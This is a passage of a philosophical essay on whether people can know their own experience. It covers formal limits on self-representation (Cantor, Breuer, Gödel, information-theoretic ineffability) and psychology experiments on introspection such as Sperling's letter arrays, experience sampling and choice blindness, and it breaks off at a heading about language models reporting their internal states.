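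A more abstract form of the argument goes back to Georg Cantor, who founded the theory of infinite sets. If a system has eight possible states, there are 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no properties that its states can have, one for each set of states. So it can't have a separate state to represent each property. The same holds if it has infinitely many states. Suppose each state represents one property, and consider the property that a state has exactly when it lacks the property it represents. If some state *t* represented this property, *t* would have it exactly when *t* lacked it, which is impossible. So no state represents it.

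This applies to every mind, however large. But most of the 256 properties are arbitrary, such as being in state 2, 3 or 7, and nobody feels that never having thought of them is a failure to understand herself. Cantor's argument gives no reason to believe that the property left out is a feature of anyone's experience.

### Telling people what they will do

Karl Popper argued along related lines in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a machine that obeys classical physics could not predict everything about its own future. One difficulty is that giving the machine information about its present state changes that state, so the information is out of date by the time the machine has it.

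The British neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied a similar thought to people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of a woman's brain and works out that she will choose tea. If every change in her beliefs involves some change in her brain, he can't simply tell her, because believing him would change the brain state he based the prediction on. He might instead look for a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But it would be guaranteed to be correct only if she believed it, so she wouldn't necessarily be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that she isn't unconditionally bound to accept any prediction of her choice, even if the scientist could predict it perfectly by keeping quiet.

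Sometimes the scientist can't find a prediction that will still be true after he tells her. If she always chooses coffee when told that she will choose tea, and tea when told coffee, then whatever he tells her is false. But Herbert Simon showed in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, that when people's reactions come in degrees, there is often a forecast that comes true when published. Suppose that a candidate would get 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that her share falls by one point for every two points by which a published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 62 would be wrong, because she would then get only 56. But a forecast of 58 would lower her share by four points, to 58, and so come true.

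MacKay's argument also applies to a complete description of the woman's brain *now*, since believing the description would change her brain. It need not apply to a description of her experience. If believing that her tooth aches doesn't change the ache, she can be right about it. Some feelings depend on what people believe about them. Someone who notices that she is anxious may become more anxious, and then more anxious still. But her anxiety can settle at a level that she judges correctly, just as the forecast of 58 comes true.

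### An observer inside the system

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer who is part of a system can't distinguish all of that system's present states. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or by chance.

For a classical system the reason is easy to see. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole, and so cannot discriminate all of its states. Imagine a system of three switches, each of which is either 0 or 1. Two of the switches are a recorder, and whatever the recorder registers about the system has to consist in how these two are set. The recorder has four possible settings, but the system has eight possible states:

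| Record | States of the whole system |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 |

When the recorder is at 01, nothing in it differs according to whether the third switch is 0 or 1.

The recorder could register the third switch's setting by copying it. Suppose the first switch always takes on the third switch's setting. Just afterwards, the whole system must be in one of the states 000, 010, 101 and 111, and the recorder has a different setting for each. It can therefore register the complete present state, at least until the third switch changes again, but copying overwrites whatever the first switch held before. Breuer's theorem allows this but rules out a recorder that can register all eight states, because some of them differ only outside the recorder.

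If we added the third switch to the recorder, it would have eight records for eight states. But it would have nothing left to observe, and it would "register" the system's state only in the sense that every object registers its own state by being in it. This seems like a very weak version of the acquaintance theorist's idea that having an experience is already a way of knowing it. Even a stone registers its state in this sense, so acquaintance would have to involve something more.

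Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting states. On his definition, an observer observes a property perfectly only if it answers "yes" whenever the property is present, whatever state the observed system is in. He also requires that the observer could swap the roles of "yes" and "no", because an answer that would have been the same either way is not an observation. He then uses a diagonal argument to show that an observer has some properties it can't observe perfectly. For example, if an observer is asked whether its answer will be "no", neither answer is correct. This difficulty arises because the question is about the answer itself, so it doesn't affect questions about pains or sounds whose truth doesn't depend on the reply.

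A larger recorder would make finer distinctions, but it would still have to leave something out. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a general feature of self-models, which keep only a coarse description of the physical state. Two different states, *x₁* and *x₂*, can therefore have the same description *z*, and the system can't tell which it is in. It also can't be sure of its own future, because the two states may develop differently. In the table above, the recorder shows 01 for both 010 and 011. If 010 led to 000 and 011 led to 110, it would next show 00 in one case and 11 in the other. The preprint attributes this limit to coarse description rather than logical paradox, and claims that it would remain however intelligent or conscious a system became.

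Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) go further in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, arguing that no physical system can fully determine its own powers of observation. To learn anything from a measurement, a system needs a standard, as someone measuring a shelf needs a ruler, and the standard has to be physically built into the system. In their quantum model, any standard complex enough to be interesting takes more bits to implement than it can read, so it can't read all the bits that implement it. Adding another part to monitor the standard doesn't help, because nothing in the system would fully read the new part.

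Fields and colleagues connect this with Edward Moore's 1956 theorem that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can establish everything the box will do. A lamp on the box may light up on each of the first million presses of a button and fail on the next. They argue that systems similarly can't verify their models of themselves. This doesn't conflict with Kleene's theorem, since a program may contain a correct copy of its own code but have no way to check the copy.

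They conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" in humans and everything else. I think this is too strong. Confabulating means making something up, but a description can be incomplete, or impossible to verify fully, and still be accurate in what it includes. Someone who can't predict how her brain would respond to every possible stimulus can still report accurately that her head hurts.

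These results also concern describing everything in a system at once. The recorder can't have the right setting for every state of the system, but it could have copied the third switch whenever that was the one that mattered. If introspection works like this, a person always misses some difference, but for any given difference, she could perhaps have done something to notice it. Ryle's regress of comments on comments left the same possibility open.

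### Proofs of consistency

People sometimes cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 as showing that no mind can know itself. The second of these theorems is the closest to such a claim. It applies to formal theories, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. The theory must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. A computer must be able to list its axioms, and it must contain enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs as facts about numbers. No such theory proves its own consistency. In outline:

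1. By a method of self-reference closely related to Kleene's, we can write a sentence *G* that amounts to "This theory does not prove this sentence".
2. If the theory proved *G*, it could also verify that proof, and so prove that *G* is provable. That contradicts *G*. So if the theory is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*.
3. The theory is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves "If this theory is consistent, then *G*".
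4. If it also proved that it was consistent, it would prove *G*, which a consistent theory cannot do.

The theorem is only about using a set of axioms to prove that those same axioms never lead to a contradiction. A stronger theory can often prove this. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

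The theorem would limit what people know about their experience only if that knowledge consisted of statements they derive from axioms. But a person with a toothache doesn't derive her knowledge of the ache from anything. She can also know that her tooth hurts without showing that all her beliefs are consistent, and some of them probably conflict.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint, argues more broadly that any finite system that works by formal rules fails to derive at least one proposition about its own limits. It concludes that AI systems can never come to understand their fundamental limits without outside help. But a system that misses one such proposition may still derive others. By an argument like the one above, the theories that Gödel studied prove that if they are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency, which is a statement about their own limits. The preprint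 adds that if consciousness includes recognising one's own structural limits, no finite system is fully conscious. That condition seems doubtful, because babies presumably feel pain without ever having considered their structural limits.

### Ineffability as lost information

The results so far concern whether a system can know *everything* about itself. *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how much it misses. The paper defines the richness of an experience as the amount of information in the conscious state, and its ineffability as the amount lost between that state and a later stage, such as a memory or a spoken report.

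They measure information by entropy. If *X* is the person's state and *p(x)* is the probability that she is in state *x*, the entropy is *H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*. Roughly, this is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state she is in. If *Y* is her report, the ineffability of her state is *H(X|Y)*, the uncertainty about the state that remains once we have the report. It equals *H(X)* − *I(X; Y)*, where *I(X; Y)* is the information the state and the report share.

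Suppose a person could be in any of 1,024 equally likely states and has 16 possible reports, each covering 64 states. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, identifying her state takes ten yes-or-no questions, or 10 bits of information. Her report gives 4 of those bits, because 16 is 2⁴. It omits the other 6, which are needed to distinguish among the 64, or 2⁶, states that the report covers.

Having 16 possible reports isn't enough to convey 4 bits. If she picked one at random, or always said "I'm fine", a listener would learn nothing about her state, and all 10 bits would be lost.

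Ji and colleagues trace some of the loss to attractors, which are stable patterns that neural activity tends to settle into. For example, researchers trained an artificial network to remember whether the latest signal on each of three channels was positive or negative, and it learned to settle into a different stable state for each of the eight combinations. Small differences between two starting points disappear if both lead to the same stable state. Perception of the Necker cube drawing may work similarly, since a viewer sees the cube facing one way and then suddenly the other, but never a mixture of the two. On Ji and colleagues' account, working memory holds information in such stable states, and putting it into words loses some more.

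Whether anyone can prevent the loss depends on where it happens. Suppose the 1,024 states settle into 128 attractors, with eight states in each, and the person then describes the attractors with her 16 reports. Three bits disappear when the state settles and three more when she speaks. She could recover the three bits lost in speaking by learning more words or talking for longer. But she could not recover the other three that way, because nothing in her working memory depends on them any more. She would need a different way of remembering, or some trace of the original state elsewhere in her brain.

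The lost detail may not always matter. In one experiment that Ji and colleagues discuss, a computer identified sounds from neural activity with 87.3 per cent accuracy. When the researchers first reduced the activity to a few discrete patterns, accuracy was still 86.2 per cent. So a brain could discard a lot of information about its own states and keep nearly everything it needs to tell sounds apart.

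Ji and colleagues also suggest that a brain could estimate how much information it is losing. This would explain how people can feel that there is more to an experience than they can say, without being able to say what. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require people to compare their description with the experience itself, as Shapiro's method seems to. But the estimate could be wrong, so the feeling would not prove that information had been lost.

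### Is entropy the right measure?

Entropy depends on what else could have happened. If a woman had spent her whole life looking at one elaborate tapestry, and nothing else could have appeared to her, her state would have an entropy of zero, even if her experience were full of detail. Ji and colleagues recognise that entropy depends only on probabilities, not on what a state contains. For comparisons between people they prefer Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a single state by the length of the shortest program that would produce a description of it. In their example, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven when Alice thinks about tennis. Alice's state is easy to infer from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is low. But their thoughts have little in common, so it would take a long program to construct hers from his.

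Using this measure, they prove a result linking greater differences between two people's minds to greater ineffability between them. This helps explain why it is hard to tell someone what an experience was like, but a person can know exactly how miserable she feels and still tell others that she is fine. Their measure bears on self-knowledge only if *Y* is her own memory or judgment, rather than what she says.

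Kolmogorov complexity has its own problem as a measure of richness. A screen of random static takes a longer program to produce than a picture of a face, because the face has regularities that shorten the program, yet few people would call the static richer to look at. Similarly, *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) considers experiences that seem to have almost no content and argues that the entropy of brain activity does not simply rise and fall with the richness of experience.

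Even if some measure did capture richness, on this account the resulting ignorance would come from how brains process information. *Now is the time* describes the model as tentative and takes it to mean that much of experience is elusive because of constraints on the brain's processing, not because science can't reach it. A creature with more reports, or finer attractors, would lose less. So the loss of 6 bits is harder to remedy than inattention, but it doesn't follow from what experience is.

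### From states to experience

The main objection to using these results to support Shapiro's claim is that they are about states, codes and reports. The box with three switches presumably feels nothing, but it satisfies Breuer's assumptions as well as a person does. To apply the theorems to experience, we need a further premise that connects a system's states with what it is like to be in them.

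Let *e(s)* be the phenomenal character of a person's experience in brain state *s*, and let *j(s)* be the best judgment she could make about that experience. The counting arguments show at most that *j(s)* = *j(t)* for two different states *s* and *t*. This doesn't limit her self-knowledge if the two states feel exactly alike. Shapiro's claim requires two states that feel different but lead to the same best judgment, so that *e(s)* ≠ *e(t)* but *j(s)* = *j(t)*.

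Suppose the box of switches is conscious. If its experience depends only on the two switches in the recorder, then 010 and 011 feel the same, and the box has missed nothing about its experience. If its experience depends on all three switches, then 010 and 011 feel different, and the box can't tell which experience it is having. The theorem is true in both cases, so it can't help us decide between them. The same question arises about the three bits lost before working memory. Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers think people experience much more than working memory holds, while others think experience is just what working memory holds. On the second view, the person never experienced those bits, so they aren't a part of her experience that she fails to know.

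It is enough to assume that a person has more possible experiences than possible judgments about them. If she could have 1,024 experiences and make only 16 judgments, at least two experiences would have to lead to the same judgment, for the same reason that at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday. A stronger premise, that every difference between brain states is a difference in experience, would also be enough. But it would mean that moving one molecule in someone's brain always changed how things felt to her, and there is no reason to believe that.

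This premise seems plausible if judgments must be made in words or in concepts that a person could use again, but much less so if Gertler is right that an experience can itself be part of a judgment about it. On her view, when someone attends to a pinch and judges that it feels like *this*, a different feeling would make it a different judgment, so there would be as many possible judgments as there are feelings to attend to. A defender of Shapiro could reply that such a judgment contains the feeling but gives the person little knowledge of it. The disagreement would then again be about what counts as knowing an experience, which counting states can't settle.

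## Experiments and interviews on people's knowledge of their own experience

Psychologists have tested people's knowledge of their own minds for more than a century, and such tests can help answer whether people ever have two experiences that feel different but lead to the same judgment. The results are hard to interpret because people can give the same answer for different reasons. A person may not know what her experience was like, she may know what it was like but be wrong about what caused it or why she acted on it, or she may know all of this and not report it. Only the first possibility supports Shapiro's claim.

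### Letters that fade before anyone can name them

People who glimpse a card full of letters can usually name about four of them but insist they saw more. Sperling (1960) tested this in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. His five subjects, most of them students, saw each card for a twentieth of a second. The largest cards had three rows of four letters and numbers. When the subjects tried to write down all twelve symbols, they got 4.3 right on average. With smaller cards, longer exposures of up to half a second did not raise the number they got right.

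Sperling then asked for only one row at a time. A high, middle or low tone indicated which row to write down. It sounded just as the card disappeared, so the subjects could not know in advance where to look. They got about three-quarters of the row right. Since the tone could have indicated any row, they must have had about three-quarters of the whole card available, or 9.1 symbols out of 12. Teachers reason the same way when they use a few questions to estimate how much of a long syllabus a student knows. But when the tone came one second after the card disappeared, the subjects got only 38 per cent of the row right, which corresponds to about 4.6 symbols on the whole card.

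These figures measure the information available for an answer. Sperling did not claim that they measured experience, but Block uses them to draw a conclusion about it. The subjects say they saw all or nearly all of the letters, and their responses to the tones show that they had detailed information about most of them. Block thinks the best explanation is that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail but could hold only about four in working memory, the small store that people use for reporting and reasoning. If he is right, people experience more than they can report, which he calls "overflow".

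Suppose the bottom row contained a K and the tone called for the top row. On Block's reading, the subject experienced the shape of the K and a second later no longer knew it. She would then be ignorant of something she had experienced, but with a different tone she would have kept the K and lost something else. She could have kept any given letter, but not all of them at once. A creature with more working memory could keep all twelve.

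Block's critics reply that the detail may enter experience only after the tone. On this view, the subject's brain holds information about all the symbols before the tone, but she doesn't consciously see each one. The tone picks out a row, and her brain then fills in that part of the experience. The tone would therefore affect how the card looked after the card had gone, and Claire Sergent and colleagues found something similar in 2013. They showed people a very faint striped patch and drew their attention to its position only after it had disappeared. Even at a delay of 400 milliseconds, this made people more likely to say they had seen the patch.

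The critics still have to explain why Sperling's subjects insisted they saw all the letters. Perhaps the subjects saw that there were letters everywhere without seeing which ones. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested this in 2009 by putting false letters, such as rotated ones, in rows the subjects did not have to report. Subjects often missed them and believed they had seen only ordinary letters. Block can answer that the subjects experienced the odd shapes but did not register them as odd.

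Both sides can therefore explain the subjects' answers. Sperling established that people lose information before they can report it. In Ji and colleagues' terms, his subjects' reports were poorer than some earlier state, but nobody has shown whether that state was already an experience.

### Feet in shoes

Someone who drives to work while brooding over an argument may arrive with no memory of the road, although she stopped at every red light. *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* contrasts two views of what she experienced. On the rich view, which James held, she had visual experience the whole time, and also experienced the seat, the engine and her shoes. On the thin view, people experience only the one or few things they attend to, so she may not have experienced the road for much of the drive.

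Supporters of the thin view often cite experiments on inattention. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock flashed a cross on a screen for a fifth of a second and asked people to attend to it. When another shape appeared nearby without warning, many people said they had seen only the cross. Schwitzgebel objects that they may have had a vague experience of the shape that they could not report. Supporters of the rich view argue that people must already be experiencing a sound if they can turn their attention to it. This argument is also inconclusive, because the ability to turn attention to a sound shows only that the brain processes the sound beforehand.

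Schwitzgebel decided to ask people about moments when they were not thinking about the question. Twenty-one people, mostly students, wore an earpiece for several hours at a time as they went about their day. When it beeped, they immediately wrote down what they had been experiencing just before. This reduces the refrigerator-light problem, because the thought of the foot comes after the moment they are reporting on. He interviewed them about their notes within a day, and he interviewed most of them on four separate days. If a participant denied having had any visual experience, he asked her to imagine a twin with no visual experience at all, not even of blackness, and to say whether the twin's experience at that moment could have been exactly the same as hers.

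He gave different participants different tasks, and some of them contributed to more than one of these results:

| Type of experience | Participants | Median share of samples in which they reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual experience | 13 | 100% |
| Something in the far right of the visual field | 4 | 63% |
| Any touch or other bodily feeling | 8 | 76.5% |
| Something in the left foot | 4 | 49% |

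The four people who reported on their left foot gave very different shares, of 16, 18, 80 and 92 per cent. Before starting, eleven of the 21 participants had favoured the rich view and ten the thin view, but their initial view had only a weak effect on their reports. By the end, all believed that people experience more than they attend to, but do not experience everything all the time.

Schwitzgebel would like to agree with them but isn't sure he can. They may have reported too much, for instance by working out what must have been in front of them, or too little, because an unattended experience could be gone within the second it takes to react to a beep. The man who gave the figure of 92 per cent had expected to find very little. He usually described the feeling in his foot as a small part of a general sense of his body's posture. Perhaps he had discovered a faint experience that the others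 were missing, or perhaps he liked the idea of a general bodily sense and then began to find it everywhere.

Better equipment could shorten the delay between an experience and the report but not remove it, because asking during the experience would bring back the refrigerator-light problem. This may permanently limit what introspection can settle. But as with the clock strokes, there may have been no experience to miss.

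### How far to trust a careful report

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Schwitzgebel makes a more general case against introspection. He argues that people make large mistakes about their current experiences, not just their memories of past ones, even when they take their time and have no reason to deceive themselves.

One of his examples is peripheral vision. Many people think they see a wide area clearly, but if they stare straight ahead while someone slowly moves a playing card in from the side, they are surprised at how near the centre it gets before they can tell what it is. A person asked to form a mental image of the front of her house usually has no difficulty, but she may become quite unsure if asked how much of it she pictures at once, or whether the door had a colour before she thought about its colour.

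In a paper with Michael Gordon (2000), he argued that people also fail to notice that they hear the shapes and positions of silent objects from the sound reflected off them. Blind people who could sense a wall ahead often believed they felt it on their faces. In the 1940s, experimenters at Cornell University found that covering the face did not remove this ability, but blocking the ears did.

These examples show different things. People can use the playing card to correct a false belief about their experience in about a minute, so that ignorance is contingent. The person imagining the house may not know how detailed her image is, but there may also be no definite fact about the colour of a door she has not yet thought about. The blind subjects were wrong about which sense they were using, but what they heard may have produced a real feeling of pressure on the face. If so, they described their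 experience correctly and were wrong only about its cause.

Schwitzgebel also argues from disagreement. James says that every part of his body contributes to his experience, while other psychologists say that they are rarely conscious even of where they are, so somebody is presumably wrong. This follows only if their experiences are similar. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that James was vividly aware of everything while his opponents' experience was mostly blank, and he is probably right about that. When people disagree less sharply, it is riskier to assume that their experiences are similar.

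The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who lent Schwitzgebel the beepers, has spent decades collecting evidence that people's experiences differ a great deal. In his method, descriptive experience sampling, a person notes what she was experiencing when a beeper sounded, a few times a day, and then goes through the notes with a trained interviewer. The interviewer keeps asking what, if anything, was in her experience at the moment of the beep. Hurlburt agrees with Schwitzgebel that people are bad at generalising about their experience. Someone may say that she always thinks in words and then find hardly any words in her samples. But he believes most people can learn over several days to describe a single moment faithfully.

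In 2008, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey published samples of inner experience from 30 students. Inner speech, mental images, feelings, attention to sensations, and thoughts without words or images each appeared in about a fifth to a third of all the samples. Some students had one of these most of the time, while others almost never had it.

Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel continued their dispute in *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). They both interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about her experience at moments when a beeper sounded, then argued over what to believe, and neither persuaded the other. Hurlburt thought her reports were largely trustworthy once the interviewer had helped her put aside her assumptions. Schwitzgebel suspected that her own theories about the mind, and her wish to give the interviewers something definite, had shaped the details.

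With practice, Melanie's reports might become more consistent because she was getting better at describing her experience, or because she was learning what kind of report the interviewers wanted. Greater consistency therefore wouldn't show that her reports were more accurate. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the early twentieth century, when trained observers in Edward Titchener's laboratory at Cornell reported images and sensations in all their thinking, while trained observers at Würzburg in Germany reported thoughts that had no images. According to *Introspection* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists had given up introspection as their main method by the 1920s, partly because they wanted data that others could check. Readers can examine every question Melanie was asked, but they still can't observe the experience she was describing.

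### Giving the wrong reasons

In some experiments, the researcher knows the answer independently. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many of these in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson and Hall, 2006) reports that the 1977 paper had been cited 2,633 times by May 2006.

In one of the experiments, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row to choose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. In another experiment, people first memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when the researchers later asked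 for a brand of detergent. They could still recall the word pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices, and instead explain their choices using common ideas about why people choose things. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

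Critics thought this went too far. Some reanalysed one of the studies and found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own reasoning. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, the ignorance they found is only of causes. They accepted that people know what they are currently sensing and attending to, and usually know more about their own emotions and plans than an observer does. Perhaps the last pair of stockings really looked finer to a shopper *because* it was last. If she said she had chosen it because it looked finer, she would have been right about her experience and ignorant only of why it looked that way.

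### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice Blindness* (2011) notes that researchers who study how people choose can't take people's reports at face value when those reports are what they want to investigate. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden published a way around this problem. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials, he secretly handed over the other one. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, the trick worked because the participant picked up a photograph with a red back while another with a black back stayed on the table, invisible against its black surface.

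*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which later adapted the experiment, gives the fullest account of the original numbers. Each of the 120 participants chose between two faces in 15 pairs, and three times the researchers swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, or 26 per cent including those they claimed to have noticed when asked afterward. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down a few seconds earlier. Johansson and Hall's group repeated the experiment with 80 people and found a detection rate of 27.5 per cent.

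Johansson and Hall's group also compared how people explained their choices when the photographs had been swapped and when they had not. The explanations did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were. The group therefore suspected that people make up their reasons even when nobody has tricked them. This may be true, but a true explanation and an invented one can also be similar in these ways.

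The result also depends on memory. A participant might have known exactly how both faces looked to her and why she preferred one, then lost track of which was which. In *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness*, Mouratidou proposes the name "manipulation blindness" because people miss the swap. On this view, awareness of a choice comes in degrees, and a person who misses the swap may still have been aware of choosing.

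Johansson and Hall's group later found the effect with tastes, smells and moral opinions too. Sauerland (2014), in *This is the person you selected*, describes a field study in which experimenters misled pedestrians about whom they had picked from a line-up. At the time, 68.3 per cent failed to report the change, and 39.8 per cent still did not report it in a later questionnaire. Vogel writes in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that researchers still know very little about how this works.

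The gap between the two figures for the pedestrians suggests that some people notice a swap but don't report it. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found in three experiments that people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. They may have been more ready to look for a mistake, or more willing to mention one.

Psychologists in Tübingen tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps while explaining their choices, but correctly picked out 84 per cent when the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs. Only 10 people mentioned the first swap at the time, although 31 could identify it afterward. Ten others never mentioned a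 swap during the experiment. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

The researchers also measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps than after correct pictures, even when the participant said nothing. The Tübingen group takes all this as conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them.

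That seems too strong. Someone who looks through the pairs at the end may see that she prefers the picture on the left, remember explaining a choice of the one on the right, and work out that there was a swap she hadn't noticed at the time. A participant's pupils might also react to an unexpected picture before she is aware that anything is wrong. The participants had five seconds to look at each returned picture before they spoke, and after eight swaps they had plenty of reason to be suspicious. But their comments are hard to dismiss. One participant was audibly surprised by the first two wrong pictures and then calmly gave reasons for choosing them. People like this noticed the swaps but failed to report them.

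### An interview that helps people remember

Petitmengin and colleagues accept that people are usually unaware of how they make decisions, but they think that people can become aware of it with help. They repeated the Swedish experiment with 30 management and engineering students, using photographs from the second Swedish study. Each student made 15 choices, and the experimenter swapped the photograph on three of them. After two of these swaps, the experimenter asked the usual question about reasons. The third swap came with a guided interview, which went roughly like this:

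1. The experimenter hands back the wrong photograph face down, so the student cannot look at it yet.
2. The interviewer invites the student to return to the moment of choosing, to hear the question again and to see the two faces as they looked then.
3. The interviewer watches for signs that she is reliving the moment and not theorising about it. Her eyes may drift away, her speech may slow down, and she may start to use the present tense.
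4. The interviewer asks what happened when she saw the pictures, and what happened next, and then divides each stage into smaller ones. If she says that she looked at the face on the right, the next question is which part she looked at first.
5. The interviewer asks *how* she did things, never *why*. If she looked at the eyes, did she see only the eyes or the whole face? When she begins to justify herself or generalise, the interviewer brings her back to this one choice.
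6. To keep the memory fresh, the interviewer asks about the remembered picture itself, such as how large it seems and where she sees it.
7. After 17 to 45 minutes, she turns the photograph over and says whether anything else comes back to her.

The questions are meant to contain no information about the faces, so any detail must come from the student. Like Shapiro's bodily method, the interview starts from something the person has kept without trying to. Petitmengin and colleagues compare this to remembering one's first thought on waking. Nobody decides to memorise it, but a person may recall it by imagining herself in bed again.

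The students noticed 20 of 25 swaps after a guided interview, but only 16 of 48 after the usual question. The paper gives slightly different totals in its description of the method. Students noticed some of these swaps only after the experimenter had revealed the trick and they had searched through the photographs. If we count only the swaps that students noticed immediately, or identified clearly and without prompting around the time of the revelation, the difference is larger: 17 of 25 after the guided interview and 9 of 48 after the usual question.

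The students also described their choices differently when guided. An ordinary explanation had about 208 words and mostly concerned the face, such as its smile or delicate features. A guided one had about 2,900 words and included how the student had chosen. One student had imagined how a woman would react if he said hello to her. Another had kept the first face in mind and superimposed it on the second.

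The experiment comes close to the kind of test Shapiro's method needs, because the experimenter knows which face the student chose. The interview, or something about it, clearly helped students know which face they had chosen. But the same person swapped the photographs and conducted the interview. Petitmengin and colleagues say they preferred this to a blind design because it changed the original experiment as little as possible, and that recordings show the interviewers did not suggest any content. An interviewer who knows the photograph is wrong might still press harder or wait longer for an answer. The experiment also didn't include students who had a long interview and then received the right photograph, so nobody knows how many of them would have wrongly rejected it.

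A more basic difficulty is that noticing the swap requires remembering only the face, not how one chose it. Students who were asked the ordinary question saw the wrong face almost at once, while those who were interviewed first spent at least a quarter of an hour recalling the right one. A student who remembered earrings would notice if the photograph had none, even if she was mistaken about how she had chosen. A comparison group could spend the same time recalling the faces in detail without discussing the choice. If they noticed just as many swaps, the result would reflect memory for faces rather than knowledge of the choice.

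The reports of imagined greetings and tracings therefore remain unchecked. They may well be accurate, since people who get one part of an episode right are often right about other parts. But an accurate account of how someone chose does not always describe her immediate experience. Petitmengin and colleagues say that people experience most of these small operations without recognising them, but some may have happened outside consciousness and become noticeable only during the interview.

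### Getting closer to an experience

In *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2013), Bitbol and Petitmengin begin their defence of such interviews by conceding that a person's report may be flawed if others treat it as an exhaustive description of her mental processes. They suggest that sceptics and defenders of introspection disagree less than they seem to, because they have different ideas of what knowledge is and what introspection should provide.

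In an earlier paper, from 2009, they had rejected the view that introspection is inner observation. They argued that a person becomes aware of her experience by reducing her distance from it and coming into contact with it, not by stepping back to look at it. If so, there is much less reason to worry that observing an experience distorts it. They also proposed judging reports by their authenticity and their consistency in practice rather than by their accuracy as representations.

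Butler (2011), in *Introspective Knowledge of Experience and Its Role in Consciousness Studies*, agrees that introspection is not observation, but thinks that describing it as "closeness" repeats part of the mistake. One thing can be close only to another, so the description still treats the experience as an object separate from the person. Butler's example is a sneeze. Someone who sneezes undergoes the experience rather than observing it or making contact with it. Butler thinks that knowing the experience consists in undergoing it, because for that moment it is part of what the person is.

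A defender of the interviews could reply that "closeness" is only a figure of speech. A student who recalls her choice has to do something she wasn't doing before, and "getting closer" may describe it well enough for an interviewer. Butler's account doesn't cover this act of recall, because the knowledge that consists in sneezing ends with the sneeze, and an interview always concerns a moment that has passed.

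Shapiro's claim is about truths, so he could accept Butler's account, as he could accept Duncan's. Butler says the knowledge in a sneeze contains no statement that could be true or false. Once the person who sneezed says or thinks anything about it, she is using concepts and can be wrong. Butler also objects to replacing truth with authenticity as the standard for reports. The photographs support his objection, because a student who sincerely and vividly described the wrong face would give an authentic report that was wrong. The guided interviews are impressive because they helped students get something right.

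### What practice can show

Some of Sperling's subjects improved with practice. On cards with six letters, one began with 2.9 letters available and had 5.8 by the third day, so his early losses were not inevitable. Another had 7.7 letters available out of nine after 20 trials, and almost 150 further trials did not raise his score. This kind of practice had stopped helping him, but a different kind might have worked, and a creature with another sort of memory might not have had the same trouble. Likewise, a different kind of interview or another sort of memory might have revealed the five swaps that students still missed after a guided interview.

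No experiment can show by itself that some ignorance is structural, because a researcher would have to rule out methods nobody has invented and minds nobody has tested. But experiments can test the premises of a philosophical argument. For example, if Block is right about Sperling's subjects, people sometimes have experiences more detailed than the judgments they then make. Someone arguing for permanent ignorance would still have to show that no better judgment was possible.

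The experiments that most clearly show people to be wrong can do so because the experimenter already knows the answer, such as which letters were on the card or which photograph the participant chose. He can tell the participant what she missed, so it was not beyond her knowledge, though she would learn it from him and not by introspection. Nobody has such a record of how the road looked to the absent-minded driver. If the driver says she remembers nothing, a researcher can't tell whether she has forgotten an experience or never had one.

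## Tests of whether language models can report their own internal states

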